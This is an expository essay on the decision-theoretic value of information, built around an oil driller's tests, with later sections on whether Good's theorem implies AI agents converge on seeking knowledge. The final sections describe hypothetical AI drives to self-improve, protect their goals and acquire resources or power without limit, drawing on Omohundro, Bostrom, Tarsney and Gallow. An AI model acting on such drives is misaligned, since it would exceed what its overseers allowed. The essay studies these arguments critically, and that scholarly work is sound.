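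The row for a credence of 0.73 shows why judging each test alone can be a mistake. After one positive result, a single further test is worth nothing because she would drill whatever it showed, so someone who looked only one test ahead would start drilling. But two negative results in a row would change her mind. Suppose she plans to buy a second test, and a third only if the second is negative. She will need the third test only 36% of the time, so the plan has an expected cost of about 2.7 units, less than the 3.2 units she can expect to save by avoiding dry wells.

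*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that, for problems of this kind, an agent that looks one step ahead can stop too early but never too late. If testing once more and then deciding is better than deciding now, the best plan is too, because testing once and then deciding is one of the available plans.

Pettigrew compares a long inquiry to a course of dental treatment, which can be worth starting even though some procedures make things worse for a while. Whether to start depends on how likely the agent is to finish and how bad an interruption would be. If the driller suspected that the geologist would leave after the next test, the driller should drill at a credence of 0.73.

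A price per test also solves the problem of Skyrms's agent who never acts. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy stops with probability 1, and that its expected number of tests is at most the expected value of perfect information divided by the price per test. For the driller, this limit is 18 / 2 = 9 tests, well above her average of 2.9.

There may be no limit to the number of tests an agent actually buys, because its credence can keep returning to where it started. This can happen in the driller's case and in an example that Hay and colleagues base on Wald's work. There is about a 1% chance that the driller's first eight results will be evenly balanced. She will then buy at least two more tests, for a total of at least 20 units, which is more than perfect information was worth at the outset. She should still continue, because she can't recover the 16 units she has already spent and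 she faces exactly the same choice as at the start.

Other problems do have a fixed limit on how much information an agent should gather. Suppose an agent must choose between an option with a known value of 0.5 and one that pays 1 with an unknown frequency. It starts out considering every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely. If each trial of the unknown option costs 0.01, Hay and colleagues' bound implies that the agent should never run more than 22 trials. As trials accumulate, each new one moves the estimated frequency less, so after some point no single result could matter enough to justify the cost of the trial.

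When several tests are available, the agent also has to choose which to run first, and no fixed ranking works in every case because the value of each test depends on what else the agent could do. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, act A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and act B is worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the only other option is worth 0, the agent should investigate A first, since even a bad result about B would not make it abandon B. If the other option is worth 1, the agent should start with B, because a bad result would now make it switch to that option.

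### Paying for thought

Thinking also takes time and effort. Pettigrew discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Jane Friedman, in which a glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building to bid for a lucrative contract. She overhears a remark from which she could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but doing so would make her lose count, so she should ignore it. But if she overheard someone describing the symptoms of a stroke, she should stop counting and think about that.

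Unlike an observation, a computation provides no new evidence about the world. An agent whose credences obey the standard laws of probability is already certain of every logical truth, so it has nothing to learn by calculating. To give computation a value, the model has to let the agent be uncertain about the answer. Pettigrew adopts a proposal by Ian Hacking on which a rational agent can be unsure of logical truths and later learn them. The model can then treat the result of a calculation as a signal. If a computer simulation would classify plots like the driller's correctly 80% of the time, running it is worth 8.8 units to her, the same as the geologist's test.

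In 1968, Good proposed using this idea to control the search for moves in chess. He later gave the name "type II rationality" to maximizing expected utility while accounting for the costs of deliberation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

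Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the theory to the board game Othello. Their program explored lines of play in order of estimated utility, and valued each search step as if it were the last before moving. It soundly beat, while examining significantly fewer positions, a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which lines to search. Russell and Wefald also showed that treating each step as the last is "untenable in general", for the same reason that the driller goes wrong if she judges each test alone.

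Calculating the value of information can take more effort than the information is worth. The driller's calculation is easy because her tests are identical, so only the number of positive results matters after thirty tests. With thirty different tests, there are more than a billion possible combinations of results. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that the exact calculation is #P-complete even when, as here, the results are independent given the state. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Computer scientists believe that choosing the best set of observations is much harder.

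A common shortcut is to pick, at each step, the observation that looks most valuable by itself. Krause and Guestrin point out that this has no performance guarantee in general. A driller who used it would never buy a pair of 60% tests, since each looks worthless alone. Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact methods for variables arranged in a chain, each linked directly only to its neighbours. These methods can be used to decide when a single temperature sensor should take readings to save energy. Coordinating several correlated sensors is intractable, so they could only approximate the best schedule.

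An agent that tried to calculate whether each calculation was worthwhile would face a regress. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian observe that the problem of choosing computations is often harder than the original decision. They propose judging whole programs instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine and in the same environment. Such a program doesn't have to calculate the value of each computation before performing it. For example, the driller can follow the rule of stopping at a lead of two just by counting results. Someone has to work the rule out once, but that effort can be worthwhile if she uses the rule on many plots.

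## Why the first small amount of information may not pay

Peirce thought that each addition to knowledge is worth less than the one before, and the driller's repeated tests only partly fit that rule. They fit it even less well if she orders a single test and chooses how accurate it should be. Suppose the test is right with probability q whether or not there is oil. If she drills only after a positive result, her expected utility is

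(0.4 × q × 70) − (0.6 × (1 − q) × 30) = 46q − 18

She expects 10 from drilling without a test so, as before, the test is worth nothing until q reaches about 0.61. Above that, it is worth 46q − 28, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.46 units.

Now suppose the geologist charges 15(2q − 1) units, so the price rises linearly from zero for a test no better than a coin toss to 15 for a perfect test.

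| Accuracy | Value | Price | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 6 | −1.8 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 9 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 13.4 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18 | 15 | 3 |

Any test less than about 81% accurate would cost her more than it is worth. Her best choice is the perfect test, but if the geologist's best test were only 80% accurate, she should not buy one.

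Economists call this a nonconcavity, a range over which each further unit of information is worth more than the one before. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* shows that when the probabilities of a signal's results change linearly, the signal's value does too, except at points where the agent changes what it will do after some result. At those points the value curve bends upward. The driller's curve has one such bend, at 0.61, but an agent with more acts to choose from can have several.

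### The Radner–Stiglitz theorem

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that a flat start is not peculiar to decisions with two acts. Their theorem is about a family of signals indexed by an amount of information θ. When θ is 0, each result has the same probability in every state, so the signal carries no information. As Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it, the theorem assumes the following:

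- There are finitely many states and finitely many results.
- The probability of each result in each state, P_θ(e | s), has a derivative with respect to θ at θ = 0.
- As θ shrinks to 0, the act the agent chooses after each result approaches a single act a*, which is the best act without information.

If v(θ) is the value of the signal, then v(θ)/θ approaches 0 as θ does, so the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0. If some larger amount of information has positive value, v must become steeper somewhere, which makes it nonconcave.

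The proof splits v(θ) into two parts. Let a_θ(e) be the act the agent chooses after result e. The first part is the effect of changing the probabilities of the results:

Σₛ Σₑ P(s) × [P_θ(e | s) − P₀(e | s)] × U(a_θ(e), s)

The second is the effect of letting the act vary with the result while the results still carry no information:

Σₛ Σₑ P(s) × P₀(e | s) × [U(a_θ(e), s) − U(a*, s)]

The second part can't be positive, because without information no act is better than a*. To deal with the first part, divide it by θ and let θ shrink. The acts approach a*, and if utility varies continuously with the act, the expression approaches

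Σₛ P(s) × U(a*, s) × Σₑ P₀′(e | s)

where P₀′(e | s) is the rate at which the probability of e changes at θ = 0. In every state the probabilities of the results add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and the whole expression is 0. The limit of v(θ)/θ therefore can't be positive. It can't be negative either, since free information never has a negative value.

An agent gains from a signal only if the results depend on the state and the agent acts differently after different results. Close to zero information, both the dependence and the difference in action are tiny, and the gain is roughly their product. For example, a 51% test would lead the forecaster who loses the square of his error to move his forecast very slightly after each result. His original forecast was the best one for his present credence, so a slight move has no first-order effect on his expected loss, and the test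 is worth only about 0.00009. A 52% test is twice as far from a coin toss and is worth about 0.00037, four times as much.

### Exceptions

The third assumption fails if the agent is exactly indifferent between two acts. At a credence of 0.3, the driller expects 0 whether she drills or not, and the test is worth 21(2q − 1). Its value rises as soon as q exceeds 0.5, because even a weak test leads her to drill after a positive result and leave the plot alone after a negative one. A 60% test is already worth 4.2 units.

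*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) notes that exact indifference is unlikely to be common. But near-indifference is enough to make the flat stretch very short. At a credence of 0.31, any test that is right more than about 51.2% of the time has some value to the driller. The theorem would still hold for her, but it would hardly matter in practice.

Rare but conclusive results are another kind of exception. Suppose the geologist can search any fraction θ of a plot for a seep. If there is oil, he finds one with probability θ, and if there is none, he never does. The neighbour who would lose 100 units on a dry well will not drill without a search, but a seep would raise his credence in oil from 0.4 to 1. The search is worth 0.4 × θ × 70 = 28θ to him, so searching even a tenth of the plot is worth 2.8 units, although such a small search seldom finds a seep.

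The first part of the same search is worth nothing to the driller, who would drill anyway. Only finding no seep could stop her, and that would bring her credence below 0.3 only if the geologist had searched more than about 36% of the plot.

Chade and Schlee use examples with the same structure to work out when the third assumption holds. In the finite case, it holds if the agent always has a single best act, which varies smoothly with its credences, and every result is possible in every state even at zero information. The second requirement rules out the seep. They also extend the theorem to infinitely many states and results, where the probabilities must change smoothly in a stronger sense. They admit that their conditions are strong, but the conditions are hard to weaken because there are counterexamples in which most of the conditions fail.

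In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) define a quantity that depends only on the signals, called the infinitesimal information distance variation. They prove that if it is zero, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the agent's preferences. If it is positive, then under general assumptions that first small amount has positive marginal value for some agent.

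The driller's adjustable test is of the second kind. Its value starts flat for her at a credence of 0.4. But someone with the same credence who would lose about 46.7 units on a dry well would be exactly indifferent between drilling and not drilling, and would value the test at 28(2q − 1). So a zero marginal value for one agent doesn't show that the signal itself is the cause.

### What counts as a unit of information

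Whether the second assumption, about smooth changes in probability, holds depends on how one measures the amount of information. Suppose a forecaster has to guess how much oil a field contains and loses the square of his error. He believes the amount is normally distributed with a variance of 1. A normally distributed signal whose correlation with the amount is ρ reduces his expected loss from 1 to 1 − ρ², so it is worth ρ². If ρ is the measure of information, the value curve starts flat and gets steadily steeper.

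Now suppose that the signal is the average of n independent measurements, each with a normally distributed error whose variance is also 1. The signal is worth the square of its correlation with the amount of oil, which is n/(n + 1). One measurement is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.67 and three are worth 0.75. Each additional measurement is worth less than the one before, as Peirce supposed. The decision and the kind of signal are the same in both calculations, and only the units differ. The theorem does not apply to n, even if n can take fractional values, because for small n the correlation grows like the square root of n, whose slope is infinite at zero. The probabilities of the results therefore have no derivative there.

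Chade and Schlee think that the right unit depends on how the agent gets its information. Counting measurements seems reasonable to them for a consumer learning about a product's quality, but less so for a firm learning about demand. In their example, the firm starts at a price so high that its sales are pure noise. As it cuts the price, the effect of the unknown demand on its sales grows in proportion to the cut, so the theorem applies.

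Measuring information by the number of measurements doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. In another of their examples, an agent chooses an amount a and gets a utility of 2a − s × a², where s is either 0 or 1. Each measurement is normally distributed around s with a variance of 1. If the two states are equally likely, the expected utility of deciding after n measurements is 1.5 + 0.5eⁿ. The first measurement adds about 0.86, the second 2.3 and the third 6.3. The gains can keep growing for ever because utility has no upper limit when s is 0. However, Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that with finitely many states and acts, the value of an additional signal eventually falls exponentially.

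The nonconcavity may depend on the units, but Chade and Schlee show that once the price is included, the net gain can dip whatever units are used. As accuracy rises, the driller's net gain falls from 0 to −3 or lower and then climbs to 3. Stretching or squeezing the accuracy scale moves these points along the axis but can't remove the dip. In general, the dip remains under any relabelling of the units if the first small amount of information has no marginal value but a positive marginal price, and some larger amount is worth buying. The practical question is therefore how value compares with price. The forecaster faces a dip if he pays in proportion to correlation, but not if he pays for each measurement.

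Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information in a signal by how far, on average, it moves the agent's credences. He also assumes that, of the many signals containing the same amount of information, the agent gets whichever is best for its decision. The value of information is then concave in its amount, and the first small amount has a positive marginal value.

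His proof tosses a coin to decide whether the agent will see the best signal for a small amount of information or the best signal for a large amount. This mixture contains the average of the two amounts and has the average of the two values. The best signal for that average amount is worth at least as much as the mixture, so the value curve never passes below the chord joining the two points. Whitmeyer proves a similar result for an agent that applies Γ-maximin to whole plans.

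If the agent gets the worst signal containing a given amount of information, the result reverses. When there are finitely many acts, small amounts are worthless at almost any prior, meaning that every possible prior has such priors arbitrarily close to it. For the driller, we can measure the amount as the average squared change in her credence that there is oil. The table compares each of her three tests with the best and worst signals that contain the same amount.

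| | 60% test (0.009) | 80% test (0.084) | Perfect test (0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best signal | 1.9 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Value of the test itself | 0 | 8.8 | 18 |
| Value of the worst signal | 0 | 2.4 | 18 |

The best signal in the first column has a 14% chance of giving a warning, which lowers her credence to about 0.16. Otherwise, her credence rises to about 0.44. The 60% test moves her credence by the same amount on average, but neither result moves it far enough to change her decision. So a small amount of information is worth something if it comes as a small chance of learning a lot.

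A buyer with little to spend may be able to get round the nonconcavity by buying a chance of a better test. For 3 units, the driller can buy a 60% test, which is worthless to her. A one-in-five chance of a perfect test is worth 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 units to her, so she should buy it if the geologist will sell it for 3. The value of information therefore starts out flat for her partly because of the decision she faces and partly because of the kinds of test on sale.

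### Demand that jumps

When only the ordinary tests are on sale, her demand for accuracy changes abruptly with the price. Suppose the geologist charges k(2q − 1), so a perfect test gives her a net gain of 18 − k. She buys a perfect test if k is just under 18 and nothing if it is just over 18. She would not choose 80% accuracy at any price. A limited budget has a similar effect. If k is 15, no test she can afford is worth its price unless she has at least about 9.4 units to spend.

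*The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) studies an agent that buys information by the hour. The agent is unsure which of two states is true and watches a continuous noisy signal. The paper finds that the marginal value of information is still zero at the start, then rises to a peak before falling.

Suppose the geologist has a meter that gives a normally distributed reading each hour. The mean reading is 0.316 standard deviations higher over oil, and the readings are independent given the state. The driller has to order all the hours in advance.

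| Hours | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 7.45 | 0.37 |

The forecaster's first measurement is the most valuable because he adjusts his guess after any reading. The driller, however, changes her decision only if the readings lower her credence below 0.3, which is unlikely after a single hour. If readings cost 0.50 units an hour, she should buy none, but at 0.49 she should buy five hours at once, for a total of 2.45 units.

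Keppo and colleagues find the same sudden drop in demand as the price rises. In their model, an agent that buys any information spends at least a minimum amount, which averages more than 2.5% of the payoff at stake. Demand is highest when the agent is most uncertain. In the published version, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2008) add that demand is zero when the agent is nearly sure of the state. At very low prices, demand grows logarithmically as the price falls, so each tenfold price cut adds about the same number of hours. Moscarini and Smith had found this logarithmic growth for samples of independent signals.

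Chade and Schlee mention work in which nonconcavities leave a market with no competitive equilibrium, because demand can jump past the quantity that sellers want to supply. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, examine games such as price-setting between firms that don't know how strong demand is. Each player secretly buys a signal about the state before acting. If higher quality makes the signal more informative at an increasing rate, each player buys either the best signal available or the worst, because one of the two is always better than any signal in between. Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that this condition is restrictive. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, also give conditions under which the returns to producing a signal increase over the whole range.

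### Small amounts that become useful together

A small amount of information can be worth buying if the agent expects to get more. *Free Information Acquisition* argues that the promise of free information later can lead an agent to acquire more than it otherwise would. Suppose the driller will receive a free 60% test tomorrow. One such test alone is worth nothing to her, but two together are worth 2.0 units, so she should pay up to 2.0 units for another one today.

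In *All Substitution Is Local*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general result of this kind for an agent with finitely many acts. If a first signal can't change the agent's act by itself, and its errors are independent of a second signal's errors given the state, then seeing the first signal never lowers the expected value of the second and may raise it. The expected utility of deciding after the second signal is a convex function of the agent's credences, so seeing the first signal can raise its average but not lower it. The expected utility of deciding without the second signal is linear in those credences as long as the best act stays the same, so its average doesn't change.

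One example has three states and an agent that plans to take a safe act. The first signal helps to identify the first state but is too weak to change the plan. The second signal helps to identify the second state and is worth about 0.068 units. If the agent sees the first signal beforehand, the expected value of the second rises to about 0.085. This is because the first signal usually makes the first state less likely, leaving the agent mainly unsure between the other two, which the second signal can help to tell apart. Two signals can be substitutes only if at least one result of the first would change the agent's act.

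For the same reason, an agent with a limited budget often does better to specialize. Suppose the driller owns the rights to five such plots, whose states are independent, and the geologist can give her ten hours with the meter. Two hours on each plot would be worth 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 units. Five hours on each of two plots would be worth about 5.0, so she should test two plots and drill the other three untested.

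Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find a similar effect when an agent must choose the best of several alternatives after a limited number of noisy measurements. When many alternatives look identical to the agent, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. They show that the value of information becomes concave once the agent has measured each alternative often enough.

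The nonconcavity also causes problems for the rule of always taking the measurement that looks most valuable by itself, which Frazier and Powell call the knowledge gradient. According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a reading list on Powell's website, this rule can lead to poor learning when a small number of measurements teaches the agent almost nothing. Frazier and Powell propose choosing the measurements with the highest average value instead. If the meter costs 0.40 units an hour, a driller who considers only the first hour will refuse it, because that hour is worth 0.26. A driller who uses the second rule will find a longer recording worth paying for, because the average value rises to a maximum of about 0.50 an hour at five hours.

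## Whether the theorem gives agents a drive to acquire knowledge

Because the theorem holds whatever the agent wants, it could be read as a prediction that AI agents with almost any goal will want to learn about the world. This would be a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they value for their own sake) would pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

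### Knowledge as a convergent goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The abstract lists a system's drives to model its own operation, improve itself, protect its utility function, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. It doesn't list a separate drive to learn about the world, although a system that models its own operation is acquiring one kind of knowledge.

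The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that filing a tax return is useful to people with very different aims, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

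Bostrom says, under the heading of cognitive enhancement, that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" as a means to their goals. He supports this in a note with the standard definition of the value of information. He points out that this value is never negative, and that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions.

In the note, Bostrom also concedes that the model makes idealizations that often fail in practice, such as that agents don't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into them. The first failed in the crime novel example, because the reader cared about not knowing the villain. The second failed when Ben knew that Ann had looked. In the main text, Bostrom adds that an agent may prefer less knowledge if acquiring or storing it takes a lot of resources, and may have little use for its own knowledge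 if it can rely on expert advice. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

An agent can seek information without being curious. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would calculate the value of learning facts that might help it make more paperclips. Humans have a separate drive of curiosity, which the article attributes to natural selection. The article compares the paperclip maximizer to an airline passenger, who buys a ticket to get somewhere and need not enjoy buying it. A curious agent may keep learning even when the information is no use to it, which the paperclip maximizer has no reason to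 do.

### From the theorem to a prediction

Set out in full, the argument from the theorem to a general search for knowledge needs four premises:

1. The agent maximizes expected utility.
2. Free information never has negative value for such an agent.
3. For most goals, much of the information an agent could get has positive value.
4. That value is usually greater than the cost of getting and using the information.

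The conclusion is that agents with most goals will seek knowledge widely.

The theorem supplies only premise 2, which is compatible with complete indifference to information. If every available observation were worth exactly 0 to an agent, the theorem would still hold, but the agent would have no reason to make any of them.

The premise that agents maximize expected utility needs its own defence, since agents that follow some other rules of choice will sometimes refuse free information. One common argument is that agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses, so any process that optimizes an agent strongly enough will make it maximize expected utility. Tarsney (2025) assumes the premise for his proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but says he is sceptical of this argument for it.

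The premise about cost is needed because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things from the claim that attaining them would help agents achieve their goals, and that the two claims may need separate treatment. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same distinction and argues that the inference fails. He gives the example that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

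A possible reply is that a superintelligent agent would have to give up much less than people do to get knowledge. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so to assume that it would give up little is to assume something about its desires. His example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own cognition first would only delay the milk. This is a fair warning, but for almost any goal, an agent that can run a test in a second gives up less by running it than one that needs a week.

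Even if gathering information has a net benefit, an agent may have something better to do. Arbital illustrates this with two plane tickets to San Francisco, one for $20,000 and one for $400. The expensive ticket would get the traveller there, but buying it isn't sensible when the cheaper one would too. Similarly, the paperclip maximizer might gain from surveying a distant ore deposit but gain more by spending that time running its factory.

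### One test and three agents

The argument goes furthest beyond the theorem in its premise that much information has positive value for most goals. Suppose three agents have the same credence of 0.4 in oil, and the geologist offers each the free 80% test. The first is the driller. The second wants the land left untouched, and would lose 50 units by drilling whether or not there was oil. The third is like the driller, except that oil would be worth 700 units to it instead of 70. Not drilling is worth 0 to all three.

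| | Driller | Wants the land untouched | Oil pays 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of drilling now | 10 | −50 | 262 |
| After a positive test | 42.7 | −50 | 500.9 |
| After a negative test | −15.7 | −50 | 74.3 |
| What the agent does after testing | Drills only if positive | Never drills | Always drills |
| Value of the test | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |

The agents would learn the same thing from the test, but it has positive value only for the driller, because only the driller would act differently after one of the results. The agent for whom oil pays 700 cares more about oil than the driller does, yet it gains nothing from the test, because even after a negative result a one in seven chance of so large a prize is worth the risk of a dry well. A negative result would stop it from drilling only if the test were right more than about 94% of the time.

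A perfect test would be worth 18 units to both this agent and the driller, because each would avoid a 60% chance of losing 30 units. But it would be worth nothing to the agent that wants the land untouched. So the usefulness of knowledge in general doesn't show that any particular fact is useful to agents with most goals, even when the fact concerns something they care about a great deal.

### Decisions the agent can't foresee

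The example gives each agent a single known decision, but a real agent would rarely be in that position. The strongest reply on behalf of the argument is that an agent with a long future does not know which decisions it will face, so a fact that is useless to it today may matter to a later decision.

As Pettigrew showed, the theorem still holds in this case. Let d run over the decisions the agent might face, and let a run over the acts available in each. The value of looking now, before the agent knows which decision it will face, is

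Σ_d P(d) × [Σₑ P(e | d) × maxₐ EU(a | e, d) − maxₐ EU(a | d)]

The part in square brackets is the value of the information for one decision, given that the agent faces it. This value is never negative, by the original theorem, so the weighted sum isn't either. The sum is positive if some possible result would change the best act in at least one decision with a probability above 0. The proof assumes that looking doesn't affect which decision the agent will face, that the agent also updates on the decision it turns out to face, and that it still has the information by then.

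For example, the test was worth nothing to the agent that wants the land untouched. Suppose that agent now learns that other people will drill there if there is oil, a loss to it of 40 units, and that it can prevent this with a fence that costs 10. Without the test, it would build the fence, because its expected loss without one is 16 units. After a negative result, that expected loss falls to 5.7 units, so it would not build the fence. The test is now worth 2.4 units to it.

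Now suppose the agent for whom oil is worth 700 has two such plots but only one rig. It can test the first plot, drill there if the result is positive, and otherwise drill the second. This raises its expected utility from 262 to about 367, so the test, which was worth nothing with one plot, is now worth about 105. The agent would drill whatever the result, but the test helps it choose where. Most agents have some limited resource, so they have a use for information about where it would do the most good.

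This reasoning favours skills and general facts over particular facts. The result of a test on one plot helps the driller once. If she learned to read rocks in a way that worked as an 80% test on any plot, and later had to decide about fifty plots like this one, the skill would be worth 50 × 8.8 = 440 units. The agent with the fence could use the same skill for a different purpose. Knowledge of physics, other agents' behaviour, or the effects of one's own actions is useful in so many decisions that it is hard to think of a long-term goal for which none of it would help.

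However, the reply makes premise 3 easier to defend by making the argument rely more on premise 4. Someone might one day offer the agent a bet on almost any fact, so almost any fact has some positive value. But if a fact has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the agent 1 unit, it is worth a millionth of a unit, and the agent should ignore it unless learning it uses up less than that.

An agent that can easily look something up also has less reason to do so early, because it can wait until it needs the information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the driller will have to decide about a certain plot, and that the 80% test costs 2 units. If she buys the test now, her expected gain is 0.1 × 8.8 − 2 = −1.12 units. If she waits until she needs it, her expected gain is 0.1 × 6.8 = 0.68 units. Buying early would make sense only if the test might later be unavailable, too slow or more expensive.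 If this were her only chance to buy it, she should do so if the probability of needing it were above about 23%. Skills that take a long time to learn often have to be acquired before they are needed, unlike facts that can be looked up in a reliable reference work.

Bostrom describes how even an agent with a modest goal might seek information without limit if looking had no downside. An AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, check that it had succeeded, and keep checking for as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. It might even acquire more resources to run the tests.

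The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that checking uses up nothing the AI values. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure it has made the paperclips correctly, and success is worth 1 unit to it. Perfect information is then worth at most 0.001 units. If each check uses up resources worth 0.0001 units to the AI, the bound that Hay and colleagues proved for repeated tests implies that it should expect to run no more than ten checks. The endless checking would therefore stop if each check used up even a small amount of something the AI values.

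Bostrom thinks an agent has the strongest reason to enhance its cognition when its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else. Both conditions raise the stakes of the agent's later decisions and make it less likely that the agent could get the same knowledge from someone else when it needed it.

### How many goals favour a free test

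Tarsney gives the phrase "most goals" an exact meaning by imagining an agent whose utilities for a finite set of outcomes come from a random draw. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of utilities, and the agent must have some preference among the outcomes. If two options are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

Tarsney defines three grades of convergence for an agent's choice between two positions. A goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position that ranks higher by that goal as the one that ranks lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to choose it.

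The value of a position depends on which lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) the agent could bring about from it. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney notes that this is closely connected to Good's theorem. He proves that having all the same lotteries and perhaps more is weakly convergent, and that having all the same lotteries and at least one more is strictly convergent. He concludes that these results cover the claim that acquiring information is a convergent goal.

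With the driller's three outcomes, the lotteries are as follows.

| Plan | Strikes oil | Drills a dry well | Does not drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drill | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Never drill | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drill only if positive | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Drill only if negative | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Without the test, an agent can choose either lottery in the first two rows or a mixture of them. The test adds the lotteries in the other two rows and further mixtures. Tarsney's result therefore implies that a randomly chosen agent is more likely to take the free test than to decline it.

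Tarsney leaves open how much more likely, since the answer depends on the exact distribution of utilities. In one distribution he mentions, the utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Not drilling then has a one in three chance of ranking between the other two outcomes. If it ranks best or worst, the agent already knows whether to drill, and even a perfect test has no value to it. If it ranks in the middle, the agent would be indifferent about drilling at some credence in oil. The 80% test has value only if that credence lies between about 0.14 and 0.73, the two credences to which the test could lead, and the probability of this when not drilling ranks in the middle is about 0.58.

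About 19% of these agents would gain from the test, and the other 81% would be indifferent. If half of the indifferent agents take the test, about 60% of all the agents take it. Information is therefore strictly convergent here, but mostly because of the indifferent agents who take the test. If the test had any drawback that all the agents disliked, however slight, none of the indifferent ones would take it, and at most 19% of all the agents would. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually involve trade-offs, so a position rarely offers everything that another does and more. He thinks the results can still be a useful approximation, just as Good's theorem is informative although information is almost never completely free.

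The same calculation supports the reply about unforeseen decisions. Suppose a fact bears on ten decisions like this one, and the agent's utilities are drawn separately for each. The chance that the fact is worth something to the agent in at least one of them is about 89%.

Some knowledge can even be absolutely convergent. Tarsney shows that this grade requires the better position to extend the agent's options in every direction. The driller's test can't do this, because an agent that most wants the land untouched can already make sure of that. But suppose a machine has three unmarked buttons, each of which produces a different outcome. An agent that doesn't know what the buttons do has a 1/3 chance of each outcome, whichever button it presses. If it learns what they do, it can choose the outcome it likes best. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes would want to know, and would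 give up something to find out. Knowledge of what one's own acts will do is therefore a better candidate for a convergent goal than knowledge of a fact like the presence of oil.

Tarsney also proves a limit on such rankings. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes equally and wants only to avoid the tenth prefers the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of goal is.

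The same is true of a choice between two bodies of knowledge that would give an agent these abilities. Even if almost every agent wants some knowledge, we may not be able to predict which knowledge it will pursue. Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. He expects it to be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many competing powers.

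### Agents that care whether they looked

Tarsney's conclusion about information depends on treating striking oil after a test as the same outcome as striking oil without one. Gallow thinks this kind of assumption is a mistake when the question is what a real agent would do. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Sia might care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, and might prefer not to know what the future holds. Gallow therefore lets her desires distinguish between the possible consequences of each act. He also assumes that we can't infer anything about how much she likes one way the world could be from how much she likes any other.

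Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two fixed plans. For example, she has an even chance of preferring "test, and drill only if positive" to "drill without testing". But Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. This favours testing, which leaves her with four plans instead of two.

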